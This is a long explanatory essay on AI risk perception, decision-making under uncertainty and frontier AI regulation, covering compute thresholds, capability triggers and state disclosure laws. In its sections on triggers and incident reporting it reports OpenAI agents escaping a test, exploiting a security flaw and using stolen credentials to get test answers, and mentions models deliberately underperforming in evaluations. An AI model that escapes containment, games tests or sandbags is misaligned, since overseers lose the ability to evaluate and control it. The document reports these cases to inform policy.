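| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem somewhat more possible. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42, which was just short of the usual standard of significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of them would pass an uncorrected test by luck even if the headlines did nothing. The effect didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

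People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do.

The critics have a better case about institutions, because a regulator has to divide a limited number of investigators between problems, while a reader can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make its documented harms less visible.

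A long argument in person may persuade people more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

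Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved further, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one.

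These people were not typical, because they had chosen to attend an evening talk by someone who wrote a book about human extinction. Before the talk, 93% of them already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study also had no comparison group, the speaker helped to write it, and nobody knows whether the change lasted a week.

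Still, the audience at the event became more confident as well as more worried. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence and estimates of the danger both rose most among people who had known only a little. If uncertainty were the main source of their fear, more certainty should have made them calmer. Perhaps they gained a definite story about how AI could kill people, which can be more frightening than a vague one.

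### Does not knowing the pace increase the harm?

A fear can have psychological causes and still be correct. One argument that unpredictability is dangerous uses simple arithmetic and starts from the idea that harm may grow faster than the pace of AI progress.

Suppose AI starts finding twice as many security flaws in banking software each month. The engineers who repair them fall behind, so each flaw stays open twice as long. Criminals then have four times as many open flaws to use at any moment, so the harm grows as the square of the pace of discovery.

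If everyone knows that the pace will be 4, in some arbitrary unit, the harm is 4², or 16. If the pace is instead equally likely to be 1 or 7, the average pace is still 4, but the harm is either 1 or 49, which averages 25. The slow outcome does 15 less harm than the known pace would, and the fast one does 33 more.

When harm is the square of pace, the general rule is

$$\text{expected harm} = (\text{average pace})^2 + \text{variance of pace}$$

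The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here both possible paces are 3 away from the mean of 4, so the variance is 9 and the expected harm is 16 + 9 = 25. If the pace were equally likely to be 0 or 8, the variance would be 16 and the expected harm 32. Under this assumption, people who plan for the average forecast will underestimate the expected harm, and the less anyone knows about the pace, the larger their error.

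### When the argument fails

The square is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how the harm from AI depends on its pace. Other assumptions give very different answers. Here p is the pace, and the last two rows subtract the harm from the benefit:

| Assumption | Pace certain to be 4 | Even chance of 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is p² | Harm of 16 | Harm of 25 |
| Harm is 4p | Harm of 16 | Harm of 16 |
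| Harm is 8√p | Harm of 16 | Harm of 14.6 |
| Benefit is 6p, harm is p² | Net benefit of 8 | Net loss of 1 |
| Benefit is 1.5p², harm is p² | Net benefit of 8 | Net benefit of 12.5 |

If harm grows in proportion to the pace of AI progress, uncertainty about the pace doesn't change the expected harm. Uncertainty even lowers the expected harm if the harm levels off as the pace increases. For example, a translator can lose her job to AI only once, however quickly AI improves after that.

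Doubling the pace of progress could also more than double the benefits. If each discovery speeds up the next, fast progress could bring far more cures than slow progress, and the chance of very fast progress could be worth its dangers. The bottom row would then be more accurate than the one above it. But many benefits depend on slow steps such as clinical trials, and some harms don't. Which row applies probably depends on the use of AI.

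If disaster strikes only above some threshold pace, uncertainty about the pace can raise or lower the risk, depending on where the threshold lies. If safety measures fail completely above a pace of 6, a guaranteed pace of 4 is safe, while an even chance of 1 or 7 carries a 50% chance of disaster. But if the measures fail above 3, a guaranteed pace of 4 makes disaster certain, while an even chance of 1 or 7 leaves a 50% chance of avoiding it. Someone convinced that AI's expected course ends in extinction should therefore find it comforting that forecasts are often wrong.

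Uncertainty can also be harmful because people can prepare properly only for what they see coming. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely and equally serious dangers will arrive, and there are only enough staff to prevent one. Staff who know which danger is coming will prevent it, but staff who have to guess have a 10% chance of doing so. This harm comes from not knowing the *direction* of research, so it can occur at any pace.

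This supports the man in Pew's survey who expected society to be too slow, but it assumes that somebody would act on a good forecast, which isn't always true. Some precautions also work against many dangers, so the more a society relies on them, the less it loses by not knowing what AI will do next. Backup copies of hospital records, for instance, are useful whether the threat is a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a flood.

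### Ignorance is not evidence of danger

Not knowing what AI will do doesn't make a disaster likely. A probability has to come from reasons to expect one outcome more than another. Counting the possible outcomes isn't enough, because the answer depends on how they are divided. If AI either destroys humanity or doesn't, counting gives a 50% chance of destruction. If the second outcome is split into AI greatly improving life and AI changing little, the chance drops to 33%, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

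Some of the reasons for concern about AI are evidence of danger, rather than just uncertainty about what will happen. Developers can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and this year OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Neither fact comes close to showing that extinction is likely.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of proof as evidence of safety. *Big bang, low bar* defends the basic rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive is not negligible, because it means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused.

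The rule needs a limit, because anyone can invent a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it would seem worth attention. A reasonable limit is to require some independent reason to take the danger seriously. Extinction through AI meets that test better than most imagined catastrophes, since the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of something that bad at 5% or 10%. These are rough guesses, but even a 1% chance would be too large to ignore. The guesses are much less useful for deciding how much to give up to avoid the danger, because a 10% risk would justify far greater sacrifices than a 1% risk.

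## How should governments decide when the future of AI is so uncertain?

Nobody knows how large the danger from AI is, so governments can't be sure how much to give up to reduce it. Waiting for an answer is also a decision, because it lets companies carry on as they are. Regulators have faced milder versions of this problem with pesticides, medicines and nuclear power, and they have several ways to act without a forecast they trust.

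### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In 1910, for example, a government could have planned its cities around something other than the car, but few people foresaw the smog. By 1970 the smog was obvious, but millions of people lived where they couldn't get to work without driving.

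Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. Governments may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence of a danger, but if they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work or do harm.

Rules for AI can miss models they should cover. Some rules decide which models need extra safety measures by how much computing power was used to train them, but a model can become more capable without crossing that training threshold if it uses more computing power when it answers. Governments also have little time to correct such mistakes, since the best systems improve from month to month and a major law takes years to write and put into effect.

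Past experience is more encouraging than Collingridge's trap suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of regulation and finds that rich democracies controlled many new dangers well. They did best in three situations. In the first, a new technology did harm in a familiar way, such as a new engine that gives off an old pollutant. In the second, engineers could build layers of safety into a limited number of closely watched systems, such as nuclear plants and airliners. In the third, the risks came from scientific research itself, before anyone sold a product.

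Regulators struggled with technologies that caused harm in new ways, whose harm depended on how people responded, or that were too broad to define exactly. All three apply to AI. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford, and in that respect it resembles nuclear power. Governments may therefore find it easier to control how companies train the most powerful models than to control what a billion people do with them.

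Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He favoured many small units over a few huge ones that depend on specialised, expensive equipment. AI is moving in the other direction, since a handful of models now serve hospitals, banks and schools. Bengio and colleagues warn that one flaw can spread to all of them. A hospital following Collingridge's advice would make sure that it could change its AI supplier and that its staff could still work without AI.

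### Better safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is conclusive. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The argument for it is that conclusive proof of a harm sometimes comes only once the harm has occurred. Governments that waited for stronger evidence about asbestos, for instance, let many more people breathe it.

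The Rio version is mild. It removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify how much to do. Other versions are much stricter. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature says that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted something close to this for superhuman AI.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strict version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. A regulator who blocked nuclear reactors until somebody proved them safe, for example, would have kept coal plants running and so caused more deaths than the regulator prevented. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projection of about 4,000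 early cancer deaths after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the worst accident at a nuclear power plant. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

A strict rule would cause the same problem with AI. Halting development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a vaccine or leave network defenders without tools that attackers already have.

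Still, the risks on the two sides needn't be equal. A vaccine that arrives five years late is a tragedy for the people who die in the meantime, but humanity can recover from it, unlike extinction. Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower form of this reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, which proposes two replacements for the strict principle. When a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it.

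Taken to its limit, the second idea becomes a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson thinks the rule suits AI very well. But John Rawls, the philosopher who made it famous, thought it made most sense when three conditions held together: nobody can estimate the odds, the worst outcomes are intolerable, and the chooser cares little about any gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The first two may hold for AI, but the third doesn't, because many people care a great deal about gains that AI might bring, such as a cure for cancer.

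*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* identifies three situations in which eliminating the worst case, as the maximin rule recommends, causes serious problems: when doing so is costly or risky, when it sacrifices large benefits or possible "miracles", and when it creates uncertain risks of its own. A permanent ban on advanced AI could involve all three. Requiring companies to test their models and protect them from theft would raise these problems much less, so maximin is a better argument for those precautions than for a ban. Someone who thinks extinction is *likely* can still support a ban without relying on maximin, because an ordinary expected-value calculation would also favor one.

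### When waiting pays

Sunstein's first proposal, paying to keep a choice open, relies on what economists call option value. Suppose that going ahead with a new kind of AI now would bring a benefit of $10 billion, along with a 3% chance of an irreversible loss of $200 billion. The expected value in billions of dollars is 10 − 0.03 × 200, or 4. Because this is positive, a government that had to make a final decision today should go ahead.

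Now suppose that it can wait a year, at a cost of 2. If the year's research reveals whether the danger is real, the government will go ahead in the 97% of cases where it isn't and stop in the other 3%. Waiting is then worth

$$0.97 \times 10 - 2 = 7.7$$

which is nearly twice as much as going ahead at once. If the year reveals nothing, the government faces the same gamble as before and has spent 2 for no reason, so waiting is worth only 4 − 2 = 2.

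Real research would fall somewhere in between. If it detects a real danger with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 2 + 5.7d, which exceeds the 4 from going ahead only if d is above about 35%. If it detects every real danger but also wrongly flags four in ten safe projects as dangerous, waiting is worth about 3.8, slightly less than going ahead.

A delay can also be worthwhile even if people learn nothing new from it, as long as they use it to prepare. Suppose engineers spend the year building safeguards that would cut the loss from 200 to 50. Waiting is then worth 10 − 0.03 × 50 − 2, or 6.5. A pause in which nobody studies the danger or prepares for it only postpones the risk.

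Waiting is most valuable when a step is hard to reverse. A company can quickly withdraw a model it offers through its own website, but it can't take back weights it has published, because anyone may have copied them. A government that is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore has more reason to delay the release of the model's weights than to delay a supervised trial.

### Rivals who don't wait

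The sum changes if somebody else can take the same gamble. Suppose that a rival country faces the same choice, and that the loss of 200 would fall on each country, whichever of them caused it. If the rival goes ahead, waiting no longer protects anyone from the 3% chance of disaster. The country that waits still pays for the delay and still learns whether the danger is real, but its expected value falls by 6, from 7.7 to 1.7:

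| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Value of going ahead | 4 | 4 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both are confident that the other will wait, both wait and get 7.7. Otherwise, both may rush ahead and get 4, even though neither wanted a race. In this version, they mostly need good information about each other.

But the first to build a powerful technology may also win customers or military power. If that advantage added 5 to the value of going ahead alone, the total would be 9, more than the 7.7 from waiting together. Trust would then not be enough, and the two countries would need an agreement with inspections and penalties. When the rivals are companies in one country, its government can make them all wait.

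A country with rivals doesn't always need to hurry. If a failure would hurt only the country that goes first, as it might with an unreliable AI tutor in schools, the other can wait to see whether the technology works. The strength of the argument that "if we don't build it, they will" therefore depends on who would suffer from a mistake and how much the winner of the race would gain. Rival countries can also both use this argument, so when one hurries, it gives the other a reason to hurry too.

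### Cost and benefit without reliable odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Superintelligence falls under uncertainty. Governments usually judge a rule by cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This is hard to do when a probability is unknown. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving out a catastrophe because nobody can quantify its likelihood could seriously skew the analysis.

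An analyst who doesn't know how much a rule would lower the chance of a disaster can sometimes work out how large the reduction would have to be to justify the rule's cost. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a rule that lowered the chance of a disaster killing all 340 million Americans by one in a million would save 340 lives on average, worth $3.4 billion. If the rule costs less than that, its benefits exceed its cost. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley use similar arithmetic to conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes. Governments can accept this conclusion without adopting an unusual philosophy about the far future.

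But nobody could detect a one-in-a-million change in risk, and a badly designed rule might even raise the risk by that much, perhaps by driving research to a country with fewer safeguards. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, gives a decision-maker little help unless the forecaster can also estimate how much a particular policy would change that chance.

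Tokson thinks the odds are less mysterious than this. History can guide separate estimates of how likely researchers are to build AI more capable than people, how likely that AI is to have goals that conflict with human ones, and how likely such AI would be to wipe people out. The record of species that died out after people or invasive animals arrived offers some help with the last estimate. Multiplying the three gives the chance of extinction.

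The method is reasonable but very imprecise. If the three estimates are 30%, 20% and 10%, the answer is 0.6%. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anything from about 0.02% to 16%. Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction, or an equivalent outcome, at 10% or more, but the large 2023 survey of researchers found at most a bare majority, depending on the wording.

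Cost-benefit analysis is therefore better at ruling out extreme policies than at choosing among moderate ones. Spending nothing on preventing catastrophe is hard to defend even with the low estimate, and the high estimate alone doesn't justify enormous sacrifices.

### Correcting harms as they appear

Some people would rather let companies build AI and deal with its harms when they happen. *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, favours rules for particular uses of AI over general rules, along with ways to redress harm. This approach fits how much people know, because a regulator can find out what goes wrong when AI reads X-rays or screens job applicants, but has no experience of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

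The approach also avoids harms that are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues point out that strict early rules favour big companies, which can afford the lawyers, and may discourage useful research. The harm to research is hard to measure because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

Governments dealt with air pollution from cars in roughly this way, making manufacturers clean up their cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this pattern as a success only where there is time to repair the damage. Compensation has a similar limit. A court can order a company to pay a patient whom its software misdiagnosed, but no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Bengio and colleagues note that even with ordinary harms, victims may struggle to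 show whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user was at fault.

Supporters of correction can answer, correctly, that most uses of AI can't cause a pandemic. Governments could therefore correct harms after the event where the damage is limited and somebody can pay for it, and keep advance rules for harms that nobody could repair. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that governments treat new rules as provisional and give regulators the authority to change them as they see the results. Doing this with the advance rules would make an early mistake less damaging, although companies may be slow to invest in following a rule they expect to change.

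### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whoever causes it and however. For example, governments could help software companies fix flaws before attackers find them, require laboratories that sell DNA to check what customers order, and collect reports of accidents involving AI.

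These measures are attractive mainly because they don't depend on everyone obeying the rules. For example, a system that screens DNA orders still works when the customer has used an illegal model. By contrast, a rule that limits powerful AI to a few approved companies fails if one careless developer ignores it or one thief copies a model's weights, and it gets harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such a rule could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few companies.

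But some disasters leave nothing to recover with, and others move faster than people can respond. A city with an excellent fire brigade still bans fireworks factories in blocks of flats. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that somebody will store fireworks in a flat anyway, and the neighbours will then need the fire brigade, but that is a good reason to have both the ban and the brigade.

In an earlier essay, the two gave a different argument against restrictions. They held that the state should not limit people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that predictions of extinction are such beliefs. Tokson answers that this standard would invalidate a huge share of existing law. Governments routinely restrict activities because of disputed risks, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His reply is a good objection to an absolute rule, but not to a more modest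 one. The more a restriction burdens people, the better the evidence for it should be, and resilience often burdens them very little.

### Policies for many futures

A government can look for a policy that works tolerably well in every plausible future, rather than asking which future is most likely. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies avoid relying on any one forecast of progress up to 2030. It rejects both waiting passively for certainty and rushing to adopt AI under political pressure.

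One way to compare policies is to ask how far each could fall short of the best choice. The values in this table are invented:

| Policy | AI levels off | AI keeps improving steadily | AI improves extremely fast | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 10 | 8 | −40 | 40 |
| Strict limits now | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Testing and preparation | 8 | 7 | −5 | 5 |

If AI levels off, the best policy is no special rules, which is worth 10. Strict limits are worth only 2 in that future, a shortfall of 8. Testing and preparation is never the best policy, but it is never more than 5 behind the best, so a government that wants to avoid a large shortfall might choose it. A government using the maximin rule, which selects the policy with the least bad worst result, would choose strict limits, whose worst result is 0.

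Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or by an unexpected route. These include hiring officials who understand the technology, building the ability to test AI systems, tracking their capabilities, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. If AI then stalled, a government that had made these investments would have wasted some money, but it would still have experts who could check the software its hospitals buy.

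Such a policy can look safer than it is. If preparation were nearly useless against very fast progress, so that the −5 in the table became −30, strict limits would have the smaller maximum shortfall. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of their recommended preparations won't be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start at once with the measures that take effect quickly. That helps, but a government that expects very fast progress may also need to slow AI down to have time to prepare.

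### Capability triggers

Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if AI reaches a certain point, without predicting when it will. A capability trigger is a commitment or rule that requires a specific safeguard once an AI system can do a specific thing. For example, if a model can give a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer must block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it.

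People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule. It protects someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 if they turn out to be right, while someone who expects it in 2060, or never, loses little beyond the cost of the tests, because they don't expect companies to have to apply the safeguard for decades, if at all. The rule also avoids part of the evidence dilemma, since the government decides on its response early but doesn't impose the full cost until the evidence arrives.

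Companies have already acted on this logic. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The companies took this precaution without proof of danger, and they applied it to a single ability instead of the whole technology.

When a government should act depends on the problem. For security, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should respond when a dangerous ability exists, not when a company starts to sell it, because someone could steal or misuse the model before then. For jobs, a government can wait until it sees unemployment before responding, but it has to build the system for paying and retraining people years earlier, since no legislature can create one in a month. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments rethink policy as a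 whole when AI reaches certain milestones, such as carrying out software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

A trigger works only if tests detect the ability in time. Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months and testers measure it every six. A model could be just below the limit at one test and almost three times above it at the next. The limit therefore has to be well below the dangerous level, or the tests have to be more frequent. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, so a low score is weak evidence of safety unless testers have tried hard to get a high one.

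The safeguard must also be ready when the trigger is reached. If it takes 18 months to secure a data centre against foreign spies, and the tests give six months' warning, the company must either stop for a year or carry on without protection. It will be under great pressure to carry on. Governments can reduce that pressure by requiring companies to build and test safeguards before they need them, although this loses some of the savings that attracted sceptics to triggers.

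Finally, someone has to enforce the rule. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain triggers, but most of these commitments are voluntary. A company that sets its own limit can raise it when a competitor pulls ahead. An outside body would need access to models before release, staff who could run the tests themselves, and the legal power to stop a company that failed them.

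Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, yet policy has hardly changed. People dispute what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues would use the results to guide continuing assessment, without committing to a response in advance.

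Their caution is sensible, but the history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen when AI passed a bar exam, so it was easy to dismiss the result afterwards. A compromise would be a trigger that automatically starts a short pause, which officials could end early if they published their reasons. The pause would protect people if the result was serious, and a false alarm would cause a delay of weeks instead of years.

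### How much should public concern count?

Someone has to choose the limits for these triggers, and the public and the experts may want different ones. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues compared AI researchers around the world in 2024 with the British public in 2023:

| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
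| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime as the top three. Researchers based in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest, so nationality probably doesn't explain the gap over benefits.

Sunstein argues that experts sometimes disagree with the public about a risk because they consider both the benefits and the harms of an activity, while other people consider only the harms. If this is true of AI, a government that followed public opinion would give up too many benefits, much as fear of nuclear power can prolong the use of coal.

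People who doubt that AI will improve lives may have noticed something that its developers would rather ignore. Most of the researchers themselves worried that some members of the public would benefit more than others. Researchers also gain money and status from AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise being sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology they have a stake in. Experts also disagree on the largest questions, such as whether AI might cause extinction, so governments have no single expert opinion to follow.

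Separating questions of fact from questions of value helps governments decide. Careful tests should settle whether a model can help somebody make a virus, which is a question of fact, and a poll would provide almost no evidence about it. Whether to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in order to cure diseases ten years sooner is a question of value, and a researcher who knows everything about neural networks has no more authority to answer it than a bus driver who would face the same danger. People may also reasonably object to a risk that somebody else chose for them, even if they would have accepted the same risk voluntarily.

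Some opinions about AI change with the wording of the poll question, but the public's wish for slower development and safety rules is much steadier. Governments can reasonably give that wish a lot of weight when deciding how much risk to accept and how much to spend on safety. Polls can't help them decide how many test questions a model may answer before it counts as dangerous.

For choices between those extremes, governments can give people a chance to learn about the subject and then ask for their views. Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration states that citizens should have access to information about hazards and an opportunity to take part in decisions. A government could choose a few hundred people at random, let them question researchers who disagree with one another, and ask them what they would give up for a lower risk. Their answers would still depend on who chose the researchers and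 on what AI companies were willing to disclose, so a government that wants informed consent may first have to require those companies to publish more.

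## How do current laws and proposals deal with unpredictable AI progress?

Europe and the United States have rules for the most powerful AI models, but none of the laws in force there in December 2026 limits how capable a model may be or how fast companies may improve it. These rules set out which models need extra attention, require companies to report on them, or allow officials to examine them before release. Proposals to slow AI down go much further, but apart from a few voluntary steps by companies, nobody has put them into effect.

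### Thresholds of computing power

Legislators can't list dangerous abilities that no model has yet, so several laws instead use the amount of computation in a model's training, which companies can calculate before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This part of the Act is in force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

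*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds based on computing power because computing power is easy to measure and a government can step in before a dangerous model exists. It concedes that better designs and training methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date.

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that better methods divide the requirement by three every year. After three years it is

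$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

which is below even the EU's threshold. A developer could then build a model with the same ability and have none of the extra duties.

Threefold is a fairly old estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) used it to work out that a model which needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. A more recent range, from Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is 3 to 60 times a year. For an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, that range has very different consequences:

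| Requirement divided each year by | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until it drops below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The low end probably has more evidence behind it, since several researchers have found halving times of six to eight months, which work out to between 2.8 and 4 times a year. Ho and colleagues checked the rate directly by looking for newer models that match an older one's capability with less computing power. They had too few examples to tell whether large models improve at the same rate as small ones. But even at the low end, such a model would start to fall below the EU's threshold in about two years.

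Leading companies also use more computing power every year, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers more and more models that are far from the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies, but regulators would have to lower it to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

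A developer can also get under a compute threshold without any general progress in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train into a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each question. None of the rules it compares imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses when it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators also have no independent technical way to check the training figures that companies report.

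The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold without a new law, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. But the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so someone has to notice that it is out of date and win support for changing it. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, which the legislature would then have to pass.

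President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers using more than a certain amount of computing power to report to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the threshold had time to become outdated.

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also bans AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people, and that ban began to apply this month.

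The Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months earlier, so the EU can revise its AI law fairly quickly when it wants to. This should reassure anyone worried about an outdated threshold. But the same flexibility lets governments delay duties that companies find inconvenient, even when AI is improving quickly.

### Reports, audits and company frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that mainly make companies disclose what they know. They apply to large developers of the most advanced models, which in New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million. The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

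| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

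A safety framework describes how a company tests its models and what it will do if they reach certain abilities. It usually includes capability triggers, and the company largely chooses which abilities count and how to respond.

Disclosure rules depend less on forecasting than thresholds do, because a company has to report a critical incident whatever caused it. Their main weakness is that the report comes after the incident. If AI agents did serious damage within an hour, a report would come too late to help the victims, even under New York's deadline. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the law covers.

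A reporting deadline also does little while a developer doesn't know that its own models caused an incident. This happened in July, when OpenAI's agents accidentally broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how the agents found an unknown security flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

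The incident was also a hard case for capability triggers. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that level. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, but it deactivated the unreleased model involved and later restricted some research and training. Those may have been sensible precautions, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its pledge, because the company itself decided whether the trigger had been met.

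Independent audits should help with that. But Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and Shane Legg thinks AI with ordinary human abilities will probably exist by then. A company could also train a model, use it for research and replace it between annual audits.

The legislators behind the three laws seem to agree that these measures are too slow. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development, with outside parties to verify it. It asked the companies to act because AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

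State laws may not survive in their present form either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that conflict with his lighter approach to regulation, so that federal lawyers could challenge them in court. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the order singles out laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the constitutional right to free speech. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should take the lead anyway, because AI has become central to national security and foreign relations.

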